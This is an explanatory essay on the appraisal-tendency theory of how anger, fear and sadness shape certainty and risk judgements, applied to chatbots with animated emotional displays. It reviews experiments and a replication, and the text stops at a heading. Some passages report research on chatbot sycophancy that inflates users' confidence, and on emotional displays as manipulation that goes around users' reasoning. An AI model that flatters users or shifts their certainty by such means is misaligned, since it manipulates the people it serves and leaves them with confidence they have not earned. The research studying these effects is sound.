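# Does a Chatbot's Anger or Sadness Change How Certain Its Users Are? The Appraisal-Tendency Framework and Tests for Manipulative AI

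## Emotion, certainty and chatbots that display feeling

The appraisal-tendency framework is a psychological theory of how particular emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, alter people's judgements. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) proposed that a person who feels an emotion then interprets later events, even unrelated ones, in the way typical of that emotion. According to the theory, angry people tend to see what happens next as predictable, and frightened people tend to see it as uncertain. Designers can now make a chatbot display anger or sadness through its wording or the way its messages move on the screen, but the theory concerns emotions that people feel, and it isn't obvious that it applies to how these displays affect users.

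Suppose a user and a chatbot are discussing whether it is morally acceptable to pay guerrillas a ransom for a hostage when the money would fund more violence. The user decides that it is. The chatbot argues against paying in about thirty words, and as the text appears, the speech balloon around it squeezes, strains and erupts to show anger. Would one expect the user to become more or less certain that paying is right?

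A chatbot's display of anger could make a user more certain or less. It may make the user angry too, and because anger brings a feeling of certainty, the user may hold their position more firmly. Or the user may take the anger as a sign that something is badly wrong with paying, and begin to doubt. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on exchanges much like this one. But we can't tell what any result would mean for the theory without specifying what "certain" refers to and whose emotion is involved.

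### Appraisals

An appraisal is a person's judgement of whether an event is good or bad, whether its course is clear, and who or what caused it. People can appraise the same loss differently and so feel different emotions. For example, if two neighbours each lose a garden fence, the one who thinks a careless driver backed into it may be angry, while the one who thinks the wind blew it down may only be sad.

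In 1985 Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience along a set of proposed dimensions. The ratings yielded six independent dimensions. Lerner and Keltner adopted these under slightly different names and placed emotions along them. They placed anger and fear differently, although both are unpleasant.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Anger | Fear |
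| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | Events seem predictable and comprehensible | High | Low |
| Pleasantness | The person feels pleasure | Low | Low |
| Attentional activity | The event draws attention instead of repelling it | Medium | Medium |
| Control | People, and not circumstances, seem to bring events about | High | Low |
| Anticipated effort | Physical or mental exertion seems necessary | Medium | High |
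| Responsibility | Someone or something other than oneself seems responsible | High | Medium |

In the table, anger and fear are at opposite ends on both certainty and control, which is a reason to expect them to push judgement in different directions. Earlier theories gave no reason to expect this because they mostly sorted emotions by valence, meaning whether they feel good or bad.

In *From Appraisal to Emotion* (1988), Ellsworth and Smith recount that they started with eight dimensions before arriving at this grid, including the fairness of the event and the presence of an obstacle. They had also expected people to distinguish responsibility for an event from control over it, since someone who forgets the handbrake on a steep hill is responsible for a car that nobody now controls. Instead, participants' ratings of responsibility and control combined into one dimension, which contrasted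 oneself with other people. A separate dimension captured whether impersonal circumstances were in control.

Certainty is also one of anger's less dependable features. Lerner and Keltner's table rates it "high", but Ellsworth and Smith describe the original finding as moderate certainty. When they studied students before and after a real midterm exam, anger was still associated with unpleasantness and blaming someone else, but no longer with certainty. They then asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant situation that fitted a given appraisal, such as one in which they had been certain about what was happening, and to report what they had felt. Students reported more anger when someone else had been responsible or in control than when they themselves had been (5.80 against 4.51 on a nine-point scale). The emotions they reported did not differ between situations of certainty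 and uncertainty in the way the theory had predicted. Blame therefore seems close to the core of anger, while certainty seems only to accompany it often. This weakens any prediction of certainty from anger.

### Feeling an emotion and displaying one

An emotional expression is a display of emotion in words, voice, face or animation, whether or not anyone feels the emotion. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, reviewed 35 years of research on how emotions affect choices and found only a few studies of people displaying emotion strategically, with mixed results. A negotiator's strategic display can win concessions, but counterparts who detect a fake one make higher demands and trust the negotiator less. A chatbot's anger is an unusual case because many users presumably assume from the start that the chatbot feels nothing.

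An animation can still convey an emotion. An, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Affective Affordance of Message Balloon Animations*, designed 30 moving chat balloons for six emotions. The anger designs use tension, squeezing, fire and eruptions, while the fear designs use trembling and shaking. The team filled the balloons with meaningless placeholder text and asked 40 people which emotion the sender was conveying. More than half of the viewers chose the intended emotion for 24 of the 30 designs, including four of the five angry ones (only 20% did for the fifth, an exploding balloon). This is decent evidence that people recognise the anger, but not that they become angry themselves, because a viewer can name the emotion correctly while feeling calm.

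An integral emotion comes from the matter the person is judging. Someone who drives because they are afraid of flying is acting on an integral emotion. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the judgement. Lerner and colleagues cite economists who found that stock markets in 26 countries did better on sunny days and attributed this to sunshine making people happier. The effect of an emotion on judgements unrelated to its cause is called carryover, and people usually don't notice it. Lerner and Keltner built their theory around this puzzling effect, in which anger about a parking ticket, for example, can alter a guess about heart disease.

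The angry balloon could provoke either integral or incidental anger. Zhang and colleagues meant their chatbot's anger to be about the moral situation, such as the violence of the guerrillas, and not about the user. If the user comes to share that anger, it is integral to the dilemma. But a user might instead feel irritated at being contradicted by an angry cartoon. That anger is directed at the chatbot, so it is incidental to the dilemma about the hostage. A questionnaire that measured only how angry users felt would not distinguish the two.

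### Certainty, stance and risk

Research on emotion and judgement measures several outcomes that are easily confused. A couple who have decided to buy a house near a river can illustrate four of them. Their stance is the side they take, which here is to buy. Their decision certainty is how confident they are in that choice, and they could have been just as confident in deciding against it. Their risk optimism shows in how likely they think good and bad future events are, such as a rise in the house's value or a flood in the next ten years. Their risk preference shows in whether they choose a fixed-rate mortgage or gamble on a variable rate that may turn out cheaper or more expensive.

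Each of these can change without the others. A new flood map may make the couple more pessimistic about the river without changing their decision, because the price is low enough. A sceptical brother-in-law may leave them less sure but still committed. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most participants kept their stance through the whole exchange, and the researchers were looking for changes in certainty. So a study in which angry people think accidents less likely is evidence about risk optimism, but not about whether those people would take a bet or become surer of a decision they had already made.

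As an appraisal, certainty means that events seem predictable and comprehensible. Ellsworth and Smith measured it by asking people how sure they were about what was happening and how well they understood it. In their 1988 data, how well people could predict what would happen next emerged as a separate element. Neither element includes people's confidence in their own decisions. A tenant may know exactly what the landlord is going to do and still be torn about whether to move out. A homeowner may have no idea what the storm season will bring and, for that reason, feel quite certain that buying insurance is right.

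Some evidence does link a sense of certainty about events to confidence in one's own judgements. Tiedens and Linton (2001) made people feel disgust or happiness, which go with appraisals of certainty, or fear or hope, which go with uncertainty. Those who felt disgust or happiness were surer of a set of unrelated predictions. This connects the two meanings of certainty, but a prediction is still a claim about events, and being sure of one is quite different from being sure that it is acceptable to pay a ransom.

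### Persuasion, manipulation and unearned certainty

Whether a shift of a few points on a confidence scale is worrying when hardly anyone changes sides depends partly on how the shift comes about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are separate categories.

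The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a chatbot, because an angry animation may come from a designer's style guide or from a model trained to keep users engaged, or it may be unplanned. The more useful part of the definition is whether the influence bypasses or weakens the user's reasoning, because an experimenter can test that.

The erupting balloon qualifies if it made anyone more or less certain, because the animation carried no information about hostages or guerrillas. The researchers assigned the angry balloons at random and gave the comparison group the same kind of unemotional text without them. In other cases an emotional display can be evidence. A patient can reasonably take a doctor's visible alarm about a scan into account, and the same applies to a system whose displays really do track how serious a matter is.

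Chatbots can also give users unwarranted confidence by other means. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They began with an idealised user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user has seen some initial data d₀ and tells the chatbot a favoured hypothesis, h\*. An unbiased chatbot would draw its next example from the true process, but a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples expected if h\* were true. The user mistakes this example for independent evidence. Averaged over many such users, the probability of any hypothesis h after the exchange is still p(h | d₀), so as a group they have learned nothing. Yet each user keeps receiving examples that fit h\* and becomes steadily more confident in it. In this model, a mistaken belief about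 where the examples come from is enough to make the user overconfident, even without bias or wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths then recruited 557 people to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone began with the sequence 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another sequence. Among people who used the chatbot with its normal behavior, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first round and the last. Among people who instead received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. The task was abstract and the stakes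 were low, so the results may not carry over to politics or health. The two groups differed in how their examples were chosen, not in any display of emotion. The experiment shows that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident without improving their understanding, but it did not test whether a chatbot's display of anger could do the same.

Misplaced confidence does much of its harm by stopping people from thinking further. Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Shelly Chaiken's idea that people put effort into thinking about a message only until they are as confident as they want to be. They take feeling certain as a sign that they are already right, so someone who has become sure for no good reason is unlikely to discover it. Unearned doubt is less dangerous in this respect because it tends to make people reconsider the question, and Zhang and colleagues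 hoped to use it this way to make people less rigid about moral choices. But doubt can also weaken a sound judgement without giving the user any relevant information, as when an erupting balloon makes someone less sure about the ransom.

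## How felt anger, fear and sadness change certainty and risk judgements

Suppose a woman learns that a colleague has presented her work as his own. She knows exactly what happened and who did it, and she is furious. That afternoon she fills in a health questionnaire and estimates her chance of having a heart attack before she turns 60. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, she will tend to give a lower figure than she would have given the day before, even though what her colleague did has nothing to do with her heart.

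Lerner and Keltner reach this prediction in four steps. The woman appraises an event as predictable and caused by someone else. This makes her angry, and her anger inclines her to appraise later events the same way, which Lerner and Keltner call an "appraisal tendency". Judgements that depend on those appraisals then shift, so a heart attack seems like something she could foresee and prevent. If she had instead spent the morning waiting for scan results, she would have appraised her situation as uncertain and outside anyone's control, felt afraid, carried that outlook into the questionnaire, and given a higher figure.

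Lerner and Keltner draw on functional theories to explain why an emotion affects unrelated judgements. These theories treat emotions as a fast way of organising a response to a problem. Anger interrupts what a person is doing and turns their attention, memory and body towards dealing with whoever caused the harm. The response is poorly targeted, so it also affects how the person sees unrelated matters.

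An emotion can change people's judgements even if it didn't begin with an appraisal. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) describes experiments in which Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards (1993) arranged people's facial muscles into an expression of anger or sadness without telling them what the expression was. This changed how those people judged later events. The framework only requires that a felt emotion brings its usual appraisals with it, however the emotion started. So the theory would still apply if a user caught anger from an animated balloon without first deciding that anyone had done wrong.

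### Predictions for each emotion

Lerner and Keltner advise researchers to choose two emotions that differ sharply on some appraisal and then test a judgement that depends on that appraisal, because the framework does not imply that an emotion changes every judgement. Risk judgements suit this test. Earlier research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others had found that a hazard seems riskier when people feel they don't understand it or can't control it. These two factors correspond to certainty and control, the appraisals that set anger apart from fear.

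The scores in the table below come from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study, as reprinted in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues, 2020). Zero is roughly the average across emotions. Positive scores mean that people feel more uncertain, see circumstances as more in control and hold themselves more responsible.

| Emotion | Certainty | Control | Responsibility | Predicted effect on risk judgements |
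| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | Fairly certain (−0.29) | People (−0.96) | Someone else (−0.94) | Risks seem smaller |
| Fear | Uncertain (0.73) | Circumstances (0.59) | Close to average (−0.17) | Risks seem larger |
| Sadness | Average (0.00) | Circumstances (1.15) | Leaning towards others (−0.36) | None from certainty; risks seem larger because of control |

Lerner and Keltner made the predictions for anger and fear themselves. The entry for sadness follows from its scores. Sadness is exactly average on certainty, so a sad person has no particular sense of certainty or uncertainty to carry over. But sadness goes with a strong sense that circumstances are in control, stronger even than in fear, and this should make hazards seem harder to avoid. Lerner and Keltner similarly expected sadness to weaken the illusion of control, which is people's habit of overestimating their influence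 over what happens to them, and anger to strengthen it. The theory offers very little basis for predicting whether a sad user would become more or less certain of anything.

In these scores, anger is also only modestly associated with certainty. It is 0.29 from the average on the certain side, while fear is 0.73 from the average on the uncertain side. Happiness (−0.46) and disgust (−0.39) are both associated with more certainty than anger is, and Tiedens and Linton used those emotions when they found that people became surer of unrelated predictions. If certainty carries over in proportion to these scores, an angry person should gain somewhat less confidence than the participants in that experiment did.

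Even the link between sadness and circumstances is less solid than the table suggests. In Ellsworth and Smith's recall experiment, students reported more sadness about events that nobody could have controlled than about events that somebody had caused or controlled (6.91 against 5.50). But the uncontrollable events, which included deaths and serious illnesses, were also more unpleasant, involved greater obstacles and tended to matter more. After Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for the other appraisals, the gap shrank to 6.19 against 5.52 and was no longer statistically significant. People may feel sadder about uncontrollable events mainly because those events tend to be worse.

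### Two older accounts

Before 2000, most research on mood and judgement relied on valence theories, which consider only whether a feeling is good or bad. The best-known evidence came from Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who in 1983 gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood and then asked how many people die each year from various causes. Those in a bad mood gave higher figures. If only valence matters, anger should raise these figures just as fear does.

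One explanation for Johnson and Tversky's result is that memory links unpleasant things together, so a person in a bad mood recalls floods and funerals more easily and concludes that they are common. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed another explanation, called affect-as-information, in which people facing a complicated question treat how they feel as evidence. In this account, someone asked how satisfied they are with life notices that they feel good and answers that they are satisfied, rather than adding up their job, health and marriage. If they realise that the good feeling comes from the weather, they stop treating it as evidence.

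Affect-as-information describes how a feeling influences a judgement, and it need not be limited to valence. Lerner and Tiedens suggest that an angry person feels not only that things are bad, but also that they know what is going on and can do something about it. The person may then treat that sense of certainty and control as information about an unrelated risk. Lerner and Keltner acknowledged that their first study could not separate this possibility from an appraisal tendency, and a study of risk estimates alone probably could not. Whatever the mechanism, valence alone cannot easily explain the results if anger and fear shift the same judgement in opposite directions.

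### When carryover should stop

Lerner and Keltner restrict the theory in three ways. The first is that the emotion's appraisals must match the judgement. The heart-attack question depends on whether events seem predictable and controllable, but whether it is acceptable to pay guerrillas a ransom depends at least as much on who deserves blame for the violence. The framework gives a fairly direct reason to expect an angry user to blame the guerrillas more, but only an indirect reason to expect that user to become surer of their own decision, because decision certainty is not one of the six appraisals.

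Carryover should also end once the person has dealt with the problem behind the emotion, even if they still feel the emotion. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) made participants angry about a crime, then asked them to judge unrelated negligence cases. Anger made participants harsher on the defendants in those cases when the original criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality, but not when the criminal had been punished. In interviews afterwards, participants firmly believed that the outcome of the first case had not influenced them, so they do not seem to have reasoned that courts were too soft and that somebody had to make up for it.

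The third restriction is that people who monitor how they reach a judgement tend to notice that their mood is irrelevant and discount it. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) found that anger did less to make participants punitive when they were accountable for their verdicts. Bodenhausen and colleagues found that happy people relied less on stereotypes if they expected to be accountable.

A conversation with a chatbot meets only some of these conditions for carryover. Users are usually not accountable to anyone for their conclusions, and a hypothetical hostage is never released, so neither accountability nor a resolved problem would weaken the effect. But users can easily blame an erupting speech balloon for their irritation, and a user who thinks "that cartoon is annoying me" has already mostly discounted the irritation.

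### Anger, fear and estimates of risk

In their first test, published with the theory in 2000, Lerner and Keltner measured how prone 97 University of California undergraduates were to fear and anger, rather than inducing emotions. The questionnaires covered, for example, fear of snakes and enclosed places and fury at other drivers. In what looked like a separate study, the students then estimated how many people in the United States die each year from 12 causes, including brain cancer, strokes and floods. Lerner and Keltner gave them the figure of 50,000 deaths from car accidents as a reference point.

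Students who scored higher on fear also tended to score higher on anger (r = 0.48), so Lerner and Keltner entered both traits into one regression to separate them. Higher fear was associated with higher estimates of deaths (t = 2.39, partial correlation about 0.24), and higher anger with lower estimates (t = −2.00, partial correlation about −0.20). Both correlations are small, and the anger result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. Still, valence theories do not predict that fear and anger would be related to the estimates in opposite directions.

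The result is weaker as evidence about felt anger. Fear-prone students were far more anxious than others when they began the study, but anger-prone students were only marginally angrier (p = 0.09). Their lower estimates may therefore reflect something about irritable people in general rather than anger they felt at the time. Lerner and Keltner thought different life experience was unlikely to explain the pattern, because studies show that anger-prone people lead riskier lives than fearful people and so have more reason to expect trouble. But they agreed that the theory needed experiments that induced the emotions.

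Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported four further studies in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*. The first measured risk preference with a well-known problem in which people choose between a programme that is sure to save some of those threatened by a disease and one that might save everybody or nobody. Fearful people leaned towards the sure option and angry people towards the gamble. The second measured people's expectations for their own lives, such as having a heart attack, developing gum problems or marrying someone wealthy. Angry people were optimistic about these events and answered more like happy people than fearful people. Lerner and Tiedens add that angry people rate themselves less likely than average to get divorced or have heart trouble, although chronically angry people are more likely to experience either.

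In the third study, Lerner and Keltner found that the contrast between anger and fear depended on the event. They expected emotion to matter most for ambiguous events, where it isn't obvious how predictable or controllable the event is, because people can then read their own sense of certainty or control into it. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, a later registered replication, also separates ambiguous from unambiguous events.

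The fourth study is the most important for the theory, because Lerner and Keltner induced anger or fear instead of measuring a trait. Participants made angry were again more optimistic about their own futures than those made afraid. Lerner and Keltner also measured how certain and how in control participants felt, and only the sense of control statistically accounted for the difference in optimism. In their 2006 review, Lerner and Tiedens describe both appraisals as mediating these effects, but the abstract of *Fear, Anger, and Risk* gives that role only to control. This matters for predictions about chatbots, because a sense of control is a weaker reason than a sense of certainty to expect someone to become surer of a moral choice. Even the evidence for control is partly correlational, because the experimenters randomly assigned participants to anger or fear but not to different levels of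 control.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a much larger experiment, run about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The researchers had some participants dwell on what made them angry about the attacks and others on what frightened them, and showed them news reports chosen to strengthen the feeling. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. The emotions that participants already felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. Women estimated higher risks than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policy measures than frightened people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*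 (2003).

Fear of terrorists is an integral emotion when people judge whether terrorists will strike again, and they may have good reasons for connecting the two. But Lerner and Tiedens report that the induced anger also changed estimates of routine risks such as catching the flu, which is carryover in the strict sense. The finding came from a broad national sample rather than psychology students.

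Most of these experiments lack a neutral group. The fourth study of 2001 compared anger with fear, and the terrorism experiment mainly did the same. A gap between the two could arise because anger makes people optimistic, because fear makes them pessimistic, or both. The second study compared angry people with happy people, which doesn't isolate the effect of anger either, since happiness may itself shift the estimates. For a chatbot, the useful comparison is between an angry message and a plain one, and only a few of the studies that Lerner and Tiedens review allow it. Fischhoff and colleagues (2005) returned to the sample from the terrorism experiment a year later and found that anger produced more optimism about terrorism than either fear or a neutral state. Hemenover and Zhang (2004) asked people to imagine that two stressful events had already happened to them, and angry participants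 played down the importance of these events compared with neutral participants. These two studies provide some evidence that anger has an effect of its own, but much less than the number of studies of anger and fear would suggest.

Anger seems to affect what people do as well as what they expect. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2010) in which angry people took more risks than frightened people in a gambling task. The same article suggests the effect might be especially strong when the risk involves righting a wrong or deterring another one. If so, studies based on lotteries or disease statistics may underestimate anger's effect on someone deciding whether to give in to hostage-takers.

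### Optimistic about what?

Angry people are more pessimistic than sad people about some events. DeSteno and colleagues (2000) found that they thought infuriating events were more likely, such as a dealer knowingly selling someone a faulty car, but not sad events, such as a best friend moving away. DeSteno and colleagues (2004) later presented people with arguments for raising a city sales tax. Angry participants were more persuaded by warnings of worse traffic delays, and sad participants by warnings of suffering among infants with special needs.

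Lerner and Tiedens reconcile this with the risk studies by proposing that anger makes people optimistic about themselves but not about the world. For example, an angry driver would expect more traffic jams but also expect to get around them better than other drivers. They concede that DeSteno and colleagues never asked participants about this, so the proposal is a guess about what participants would have answered. It also fits poorly with Lerner and Keltner's 2000 study, in which anger-prone students gave lower estimates of deaths nationwide.

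Another possibility is that anger raises estimates of harms that someone is to blame for and lowers estimates of harms like strokes and floods. That would explain the results for the faulty car and the brain cancer, but not for terrorism. Someone is clearly to blame for terrorism, yet angry people rated it as less likely than frightened people did. Maybe that difference came mostly from fear raising estimates. Until someone resolves this, "anger makes people see less risk" is too simple. An angry user might well think guerrillas are more likely to misuse a ransom, while feeling more confident in their own ability to handle the negotiations well.

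### What sadness does

Good evidence shows that sadness changes judgements, but little of it concerns certainty. In experiments by Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, sad participants judged events caused by circumstances to be more likely than angry participants did. When they read about an awkward social event whose cause was unclear, sad participants attributed more of it to the situation, while angry participants tended to blame a person. This is the pattern one would expect from the control and responsibility scores, and it was the first demonstration that two unpleasant emotions can affect later judgements in opposite directions.

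In 2004 Lerner, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein showed people film clips that made them sad, disgusted or neither, then had them price an everyday item with real money at stake. People normally demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Sadness reversed this effect by lowering the price at which people would sell the item and raising the price they would pay for it. Disgust lowered both prices. Lerner and colleagues reasoned that sadness comes from loss and makes people want to change their circumstances, while disgust makes them want to get rid of things and avoid taking in anything new.

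This is striking evidence of carryover, because participants had a financial reason to ignore the film. But the explanation relies on what sad people want, not on how certain they feel. It could not have been inferred from the scores in the table, and it doesn't predict how a chatbot that made a user sad would affect their confidence in a moral decision.

Real situations are also likely to mix emotions. A user thinking about a hostage may be angry at the guerrillas and sad for the family. Lerner and Tiedens argue that the person's appraisals, not the names of their emotions, determine how later judgements are affected. If this mixture came with high certainty and a sense that circumstances controlled events, they would expect the user to explain later events as a sad person would, but with an angry person's certainty. This makes the framework more flexible but harder to refute, because an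 unexpected result can always be attributed to an unusual mix of appraisals. Experimenters can guard against this by measuring the appraisals before the judgement.

### Certainty and careless thinking

Emotions may also affect how hard people think. Psychologists often distinguish systematic processing, in which people weigh details and the quality of arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Early research seemed to show that good moods made people careless and bad moods made them careful, but the bad mood in those experiments was nearly always sadness.

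Angry people behave more like happy people in this respect. Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994) found that angry people relied on stereotypes more than sad people did, and that they were persuaded by superficial features of a speaker while paying little attention to the arguments. Small and Lerner (2005) asked participants to decide how much public assistance welfare recipients should get. Angry participants gave less than sad ones. When everyone had to do a second mental task at the same time, sad participants became as ungenerous as angry ones, whose decisions stayed the same. The second task probably kept sad participants from thinking carefully, which angry participants had not been doing in the first place.

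Tiedens and Linton (2001) proposed that certainty explains this pattern better than valence does. If people stop thinking once they feel sure enough, as Chaiken held, a feeling of certainty left over from an unrelated emotion should make them careless. After their experiment on unrelated predictions, they ran three more to test this. People feeling emotions that go with certainty relied more on whether a persuasive message came from an expert, stereotyped more, and paid less attention to how good an argument was than people feeling emotions that go with uncertainty. One comparison was between anger and worry, which are both unpleasant, so valence cannot explain the difference.

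According to Lerner and Tiedens, participants' sense of certainty statistically accounted for the effects. Tiedens and Linton also varied certainty separately from emotion and found that it changed people's thinking by itself. Because they manipulated certainty directly, their evidence that it plays a causal role is stronger than the evidence for control from the 2001 mediation analysis. So there is better evidence that certainty is a mechanism in careless thinking than in judgements of risk.

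Careless thinking could lead an angry user either to keep their stance or to abandon it. A user who skims the chatbot's case against the ransom might dismiss it and stay just as sure as before, but one who regards the chatbot as an expert could accept a poor argument. Tiedens and Linton's results fit either outcome, depending on which rule of thumb the user applies. The results do predict that an angry user would respond less to the difference between strong and weak arguments, which an experiment could test by varying the quality of the chatbot's arguments.

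Anger often comes with a sense of injustice and a wish to put it right. Lerner and Tiedens allow that angry people may therefore think harder than sad people if they believe careful thought would help. A user might then read the chatbot's argument closely when angry about the kidnapping, but barely read it when angry at the chatbot.

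## How well the predictions have held up

Lerner and Keltner's 2001 article *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, which contains the framework's best-known experiments, had almost 5,000 citations on Google Scholar by March 2022. Sirui Lu, Emir Efendić and Gilad Feldman could not find a published direct replication. They also doubted the article's statistics. Two of its first three studies had only 75 and 118 participants, and Lerner and Keltner had counted p-values of 0.055 and 0.08 as support because they used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

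Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated those three studies as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and analyses before the researchers collect data. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* online in December 2025. The detailed figures come from the manuscript accepted in June 2024, which has the same sample and conclusions as the published abstract.

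### What the replication found

The participants were 780 American adults, recruited online, with an average age of 43. They filled in questionnaires on how prone they were to anger, fear, happiness and hope. They then rated 23 events, such as having a heart attack within ten years or marrying someone wealthy, from −4 (much less likely to happen to them than to similar people) to 4 (much more likely). The researchers reversed the ratings of bad events so that a higher score always meant more risk optimism. To measure risk preference, they used the problem about choosing a programme to fight a disease, but multiplied the number of lives at stake by 1,000, because after COVID-19 a threat to 600 people might have seemed too small for a pandemic.

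As in the original, Lu and colleagues entered anger, fear and happiness into one regression, which estimates how each is related to the outcome when the other two are held constant. The standard deviations and correlations in the manuscript show that the coefficients are in the units of the questionnaires, although they are labelled β, which usually means standardised. Standardising them lets readers compare them across scales, and reduces anger's coefficient for overall risk optimism from 0.22 to about 0.13. Someone one standard deviation angrier than average, but no more fearful and no less happy, would therefore be about 0.13 standard deviations more optimistic. The table gives all the coefficients in standardised form.

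| Outcome | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk optimism, all events | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.39 |
| Good events | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Bad events (reversed) | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous events | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Unambiguous events | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| Risk preference (choosing the gamble) | 0.18 | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.11 |

As the framework predicts, anger was associated with optimism and fear with pessimism, both across all events combined and for good and ambiguous events separately. For bad events, anger was associated with pessimism, as fear was, which older valence theories predict. For unambiguous events, Lerner and Keltner's results had suggested that anger would resemble fear, but anger had no clear relationship with optimism.

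The results for risk preference supported half of the framework's prediction. Angrier people leaned towards the gamble, but fearful people did not lean towards the sure option. The missing result for fear is harder to explain away because the disease problem used to measure risk preference probably worked as intended. People preferred the gamble more when the problem described deaths (an average of 3.61 on a six-point scale) than when it described lives saved (2.80), which is clearly the usual framing effect. Lu and colleagues reported no framing effect, and partly for that reason suspected that the pandemic had distorted people's answers. But their test seems to estimate the effect for someone who scores zero on every emotion questionnaire, which is impossible because the scales start at one.

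Chris Chambers, who handled the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024). "Mixed" seems fair, but the table also shows a problem for the framework that the word doesn't convey.

### Optimism that includes more accidents

Of the 23 events, 11 were good and 12 were bad. In questionnaire units, anger's coefficient was 0.68 for the good events and −0.20 for the bad ones, and the overall figure of 0.22 is the weighted average of the two. The researchers had reversed the ratings of bad events, so the negative coefficient means that angrier people thought bad events were more likely to happen to them. With fear and happiness held constant, angrier people expected more awards and job offers but also more accidents and lawsuits.

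It's hard to call this optimism, because angry people may expect more eventful lives or may just give higher ratings on any scale. Participants' ratings of good events were also unrelated to their ratings of bad ones (r = −0.01), so the overall score doesn't measure a single outlook. In 2001, Lerner and Keltner had reported the same pattern for good events as for bad ones, which is probably the most important difference between the original and the replication. Much of the interest in angry people's optimism comes from the idea that they underestimate dangers to themselves, but the replication found a small relationship in the opposite direction.

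The result for ambiguous events has a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues first used Lerner and Keltner's list of ambiguous events, but they also asked participants how certain and controllable each event seemed. Participants disagreed with the list, rating a heart attack, for instance, as clearly uncertain and uncontrollable. When the researchers sorted the events by these ratings, the coefficient for anger was 0.63 for ambiguous events and only 0.04 for the rest. This difference fits the theory, but six of the seven events in the new ambiguous group were good ones. Given how anger related to good and bad events in general, that mixture alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.55. The original list has a more even mixture, and there the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous events is too large for the mixture to explain. So ambiguity may well matter, but less than the new sorting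 suggests.

### People who are angry and afraid

Another reason to be careful with the claim that angry people are optimistic is that the unadjusted correlation between anger and risk optimism was −0.15, so angrier people were on average less optimistic. The relationship became positive only when Lu and colleagues held fear and happiness constant.

Suppose, for example, that anger adds one point to a person's optimism, fear subtracts four, and most angry people are also afraid.

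| Emotional state | Number of people | Optimism score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither angry nor afraid | 4 | 5 |
| Angry only | 1 | 6 |
| Afraid only | 1 | 1 |
| Angry and afraid | 4 | 2 |

Among people who are equally afraid, the angry ones are always one point more optimistic. Anger appears to go with pessimism in the overall averages only because four of the five angry people are also afraid. The five angry people average 2.8, and the five who are not angry average 4.2.

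The same thing happened in the replication, where anger correlated at 0.54 with fear and −0.47 with happiness. For someone one standard deviation angrier than average, the anger itself adds 0.13. But such a person is typically also more fearful, which subtracts 0.11, and less happy, which subtracts another 0.18. The total is −0.16, which matches the observed correlation of −0.15 apart from rounding.

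Users who are one standard deviation above average in both anger and fear also tend to be less happy than average. Taking this into account, the regression implies that they would be about 0.35 standard deviations less optimistic than the average person. Their anger makes them only slightly less gloomy than equally frightened and unhappy people who aren't angry.

The adjusted coefficient is the right one for testing the theory, because the theory is about what anger contributes by itself. The unadjusted relationship may be better for predicting what real users will do, since real provocations rarely cause only one emotion. If an angry chatbot left its users irritated, uneasy and less cheerful, the framework would not clearly predict optimism. An experimenter who measured only anger might then conclude that the theory had failed, when in fact the users' fear had outweighed their anger.

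If anger makes people unhappy, adjusting for happiness also removes part of anger's effect from the estimate. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether anger causes unhappiness or the reverse.

### The trouble with hope

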